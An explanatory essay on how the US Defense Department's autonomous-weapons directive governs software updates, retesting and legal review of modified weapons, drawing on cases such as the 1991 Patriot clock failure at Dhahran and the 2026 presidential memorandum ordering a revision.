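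The service that wants the update first judges whether it needs a senior review. It can consult a working group of policy, legal and testing staff, but does not have to. The directive also exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles or drones. A service that relies on an exemption must document its decision, but the directive does not require the same of a service that decides an update falls within an earlier approval. A doubtful decision of that kind may therefore never reach anyone who could question it.

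The table applies the directive to five hypothetical changes.

| Change | New senior review? | What else the directive requires |
|---|---|---|
| A drone approved for attacking tanks gains the ability to attack trucks | Yes, if trucks fall outside the earlier approval | Retesting and legal review |
| Its developer retrains the recogniser on more pictures of tanks | Unclear | Retesting and legal review |
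| The enemy starts to use decoys, and the drone stays the same | No | Monitoring that shows whether more tests are necessary |
| A ship's missile defence, supervised by an operator, gets new software | No, because the system is exempt | Retesting and legal review |
| A headquarters gets new software that recommends targets | No, unless the software counts as part of a weapon | Nothing, if it is not part of a weapon |

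The last case, software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, may become the most important. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this software should count as a weapon system itself. Otherwise, an update could change which targets a headquarters recommends to every unit without a senior review, while a smaller change to a single drone would require one.

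### Retesting after a change

The duty to retest is much broader than the duty to seek a new approval. It also covers semi-autonomous and exempt weapons, and applies to any change made after the first full operational test, in which military users try the weapon in realistic conditions. The developer must show that the change has not degraded "critical safety features", using automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible. This is regression testing, although the directive does not use that term here. The requirement is narrower than the comparisons a careful civilian developer would make, because an update could pass even if it made the weapon perform worse in every respect other than safety.

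The tests must also identify any new operating state. An operating state is what the system is doing at a given moment. A loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target, might be searching, tracking, attacking or returning. A table called the state transition matrix lists how the weapon can move between states. If an update adds a state, testers may have to examine how the weapon behaves in it. If the update changes the matrix, the whole weapon may need another operational test.

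If an update allowed the munition to go directly from searching to attacking when it lost radio contact, testers would find the change in the matrix and should test it fully. If the developer instead retrained the recogniser, and the new version mistook tractors for tanks more often, the munition would have the same four states and the same routes between them, but it would enter the attacking state over the wrong vehicles. A method based on states works well for written rules but can miss this kind of error, which is typical of learned models. The tests of safety features would have to catch it, and they can do so only if they include enough tractors. The search for worst-case failures described in the department's 2025 guidebook would help find such errors.

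A weapon's conditions of use can change even when its design does not, so the service that owns it must monitor both to find out when either has changed enough to require more testing. The directive requires the senior officials to check, before the weapon is fielded, that this monitoring is in place and covers changes in the data the weapon receives. They must also check that tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

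In an emergency, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews. The waiver does not cover the separate section on testing, so the service would still have to test the weapon. But it would remove the step where officials outside the service confirm that the tests took place.

Practice may fall short of these rules. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, published a survey of ten officials who each worked on a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). An official who does not know this cannot have planned how a monitor would decide when to retest the system. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate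 how common such uncertainty is, and some were at an early stage. The survey also concerned guidelines from 2021, not the directive.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also calls for yearly reviews of the directive to keep up with advances in AI. It requires the military to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to test, evaluate and validate its AI systems rigorously. It does not specify how the rules on modified weapons should change.

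The 90-day deadline for the update fell on 3 September. *Trump’s AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from that week, still treated the update as forthcoming. The department did not appear to have published a new version by mid-November, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules.

Former officials mostly agreed about the order itself. Mike Horowitz, who helped write the previous administration's policies on military AI, told Breaking Defense that he saw much more continuity than change, and that the department had already announced an update (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*). Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, thought three months would be enough for modest changes but not for a sweeping revision. Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried, and warned in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth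 that an update with much weaker safeguards would risk attacks on civilians and friendly forces (Gallego, 2026). He also asked how the department would prevent such attacks if it shortened testing.

The June memorandum also requires the military to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that military forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This lets the military test a supplier's new model before anyone relies on it. But a company must also wait for approval before correcting a dangerous fault, so the approving office needs a fast way to approve corrections.

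A defence bill approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June 2026 would put the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would also create a shared record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This record would be valuable for updates because serious failures are rare, and one service may never see a failure that another has already had. The bill had not become law by 17 November. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), it will expire if Congress does not pass a final version before 3 January 2027.

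The bill makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the independent test office, responsible for checking that weapons work against an adaptive enemy. Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in 2025, and the administration's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. With these cuts, the office could still write standards, but it would be less able to examine frequent updates.

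### Faster approval for defences against drones

A separate memo sets out a quicker approval process for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes rules under which a service will not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Officials can give temporary or conditional approval when tests show that the risk is low or manageable. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth issued a corrected copy of what appears to be the same memo on 10 November 2026.

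Reusing an earlier safety review makes sense when the system is the same. But only tests can show whether a change to a learned model has created a new risk, so officials should skip the full review only when an automated regression suite shows no new dangerous errors.

The memo also requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to give written reasons for refusing a request, which go to a central task force. If an official does not act within 30 days, the person who made the request notifies the defence secretary's office. These measures should reduce pointless delay, but an official with a vague doubt about an update, like the testers who found GPT-4o's behaviour slightly off, will find it easier to approve the update than to refuse it.

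Programmers increasingly use AI to write updates, which adds another source of errors. An instruction on military software that took effect on 8 September treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Developers must also record the models, versions and important datasets they used to produce or test the software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. For learned components, this record matters more than a person's approval because nobody can review them line by line.

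### How updates have fared in war

The best-documented military case involves software with hand-written rules rather than machine learning. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery failed to track the missile because of an error in its clock. A 1992 GAO investigation found that the Army already had a corrected version of the software, which reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

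The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact binary form, and the computer cut the number off after 24 digits, which made each count wrong by about 0.000000095 seconds. In 100 hours, there are 3.6 million tenths of a second:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the battery looked for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. The Army had designed Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours at each site, but the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

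An earlier update had contributed to the failure. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate way to convert the time but had not used it everywhere in the code. To predict where a missile would be, the computer subtracted one time from another. Before the update, both times had the same error, so it cancelled out. Afterward, one time was accurate and the other was not, so the difference was wrong. Improving one part of the system had made the whole system worse, which can also happen with learned models that depend on each other.

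Israeli forces reported on 11 February that their Patriot batteries lost accuracy after eight hours. The Army released corrected software on 16 February, but it took ten more days to reach Dhahran, a delay Army officials blamed on wartime transport. Cutting the testing short would have saved a few days at most, while faster delivery could have saved the soldiers. A clear instruction to restart the computer could also have saved them, since restarting took about a minute and reset the clock. But Patriot units were warned on 21 February only about "very long" running times, without being told how long that was.

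Patriot also did harm by firing when it should not have. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the system's criteria for recognising one class of missile were too broad, because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. Narrower settings might have protected the Tornado, but settings that are too narrow let real missiles through. Anyone who updates a system like this has to test it on friendly aircraft as well as enemy missiles. The directive would probably exempt a Patriot battery defending a base from senior review, so the duty to retest is the main protection.

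The Pentagon made a more cautious choice with the F-35 fighter. In July 2023, it stopped accepting new aircraft because the software for their upgraded computers was not ready. A year later, it began accepting them with an interim version that pilots could use for training but not for combat. Limiting the release this way kept unfinished software out of battle, but the services waited a long time for aircraft they had ordered because a large hardware upgrade depended on one software release.

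### Legal review of a changing weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, though few publish their reviews. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 also requires a legal review when autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons are modified, including those exempt from senior review.

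Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask whether any treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at military targets. Altering a part of a rifle hardly changes the answers, but retraining a weapon that recognises its own targets can change the third, because that answer depends on measured performance. If a reviewer relied on tests in which the recogniser mistook 1 civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a tank, and a retrained version does so for 1 in 500, the original review is based on an error rate that no longer applies.

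The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, published a guide to legal reviews of weapons in 2006. It calls for a new review when a modification alters a weapon's function, or when a state modifies a weapon that has already passed. A strict reading would require a review after every change to the model in a weapon that learns in service. No legal office could do that for a model that changes every hour, so this reading would in effect ban such learning in anything that affects the choice of targets. Its supporters can argue that the ban is right, because a commander who does not know how a weapon will behave cannot judge whether an attack is lawful.

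The opposing argument is that lawyers have never reviewed every alteration to a weapon. They review a type of weapon for its intended use, and could likewise review a learning weapon by approving the limits within which it may change. The weapon would need another review only if it changed beyond those limits. Medical regulators do something similar when they approve a plan for later changes.

Whether limits on a weapon that keeps learning work depends on whether a component that does not learn can enforce them. In a munition that attacks enemy radars, for example, a fixed program can restrict attacks to certain frequencies, a certain area and a certain period, while a learned component gets better at picking out the signal. Whatever the learned component does, the munition cannot attack a bus that emits no radar signal. A weapon that learns to recognise armed people has no comparable fixed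 check, because the model itself makes the difficult judgment of who is armed. The case for reviewing each new version of such a weapon before use is much stronger, and the developer can make that possible by locking the model between periodic updates.

The directive has no separate rule for weapons that learn in service. A state that wants to allow them should at least require the weapon to save each version of its model, so that investigators of an unlawful attack can tell whether lawyers had approved the version that carried it out.

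### Why staged release transfers poorly

A civilian developer can give an update to 1% of users and count what goes wrong, but an air-defence battery may go for years without firing at an enemy. If an army gives new software to 4 of its 40 batteries and nothing attacks them, this first stage produces no evidence about interceptions, however long it lasts. Live firing trials also produce little evidence, because they are too expensive to run often. With 95% confidence, 20 successful shots in a row show only that the failure rate is below about 14%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 successful shots in a row.

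In war, the enemy decides which batteries to attack and how. The units with the new version may therefore face harder or easier attacks than the rest, which would make the comparison between versions unreliable. The enemy also learns from the first stage. Suppose a target recogniser misses 1 vehicle in 100, mostly those under a particular kind of netting. Once the enemy notices, it can put that netting on every vehicle, and the recogniser may miss most of them. An early release to a small force can give the enemy time to prepare before the rest of the army has the update.

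Rolling back an update is also less useful in military systems. A rollback cannot undo a missile launch or a death. It also restores a version that the enemy may already know how to defeat, which may be why the system was updated. Units cut off by radio jamming will not receive the order to roll back, so different units may run different versions for some time. This is dangerous for systems that share information about who is friendly.

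Shadow runs transfer better, at least for one kind of error. Suppose an air-defence radar tracks 1,000 civilian flights a day, and the new software classifies them in the background with no power to fire. If it classes no airliner as hostile in 30 days, the rule of three puts the rate of that error below 1 in 10,000. The real limit would be somewhat higher because many flights repeat the same routes. The run gives useful evidence about harm to civilians without putting anyone at risk, but it does not show whether the software would stop a real attack or still recognise an airliner while an enemy was jamming the radar.

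### How fast to update in wartime

The argument for fast updates is that attacks continue to get through while a fix is being tested. In Ukraine, both sides keep changing their drones and the jammers used against them, so a method that works may stop working within weeks. Suppose a base faces 20 attacking drones a day and its defences normally miss 2% of them. The enemy then introduces a decoy that raises the miss rate to 10%, which adds 1.6 hits a day. Testing a corrected version for 30 days would mean 48 extra hits, compared with about 3 if it were tested for 2 days. The longer test is worthwhile only if it is likely to prevent more harm than the additional 45 hits would cause.

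In peacetime, no drones attack the base, and the same 30 days of testing do very little harm. How long to test therefore depends on the circumstances as well as on the update. This is a reason to test likely updates before a war begins. Engineers can prepare versions for several countermeasures an enemy might adopt, test them thoroughly, and keep them ready.

Shanahan supports moving fast but told Breaking Defense that speed without proper testing is "a catastrophe waiting to happen". Gallego points out that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into attacking civilians or allied troops, a danger the drone example leaves out. The enemy might do this because one such incident could lead an ally to close its bases or airspace to American forces, which would help the enemy more than making the weapon miss. Even a short test should therefore include people who try to make the weapon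 attack the wrong target.

Letting the unit that uses a weapon test its updates can save time. Soldiers at the front know the local terrain and the latest jamming better than a distant laboratory, and they can see within a day whether an update restores a drone's ability to find its targets. But their trials could easily miss a rare but serious fault. Fifty trials without a wrong target show only that the error rate is below about 6%. A unit under attack also has a strong incentive to accept an update that solves its immediate problem. The unit's trials can therefore replace a laboratory's judgment of whether an update is useful, but not the laboratory's tests of whether the weapon will attack civilians or friendly forces.

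A more radical option is to stop retesting after every change. This is reasonable for full operational tests, which can take months and would make frequent updates impossible if repeated each time, but much less so for automated tests, which can run overnight and which the directive already prefers. The developers who skipped tests at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital thought the change was too small to need them. When a change affects how the system chooses targets, the minimum should be a case-by-case comparison with the old version on recordings of civilians, friendly forces and known decoys, with a strict limit on wrong attacks that the old version would not have made.

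If a commander cannot wait even for that, the army can release the update but restrict its use. The new recogniser might suggest targets to an operator who approves each one, or the weapon might attack only inside an area that troops have confirmed is free of civilians. The army gets some of the benefit at once, and each target the operator rejects becomes a test case. But an operator who has seconds to decide may approve almost everything, so requiring approval protects people only if the operator has enough time to check each target.
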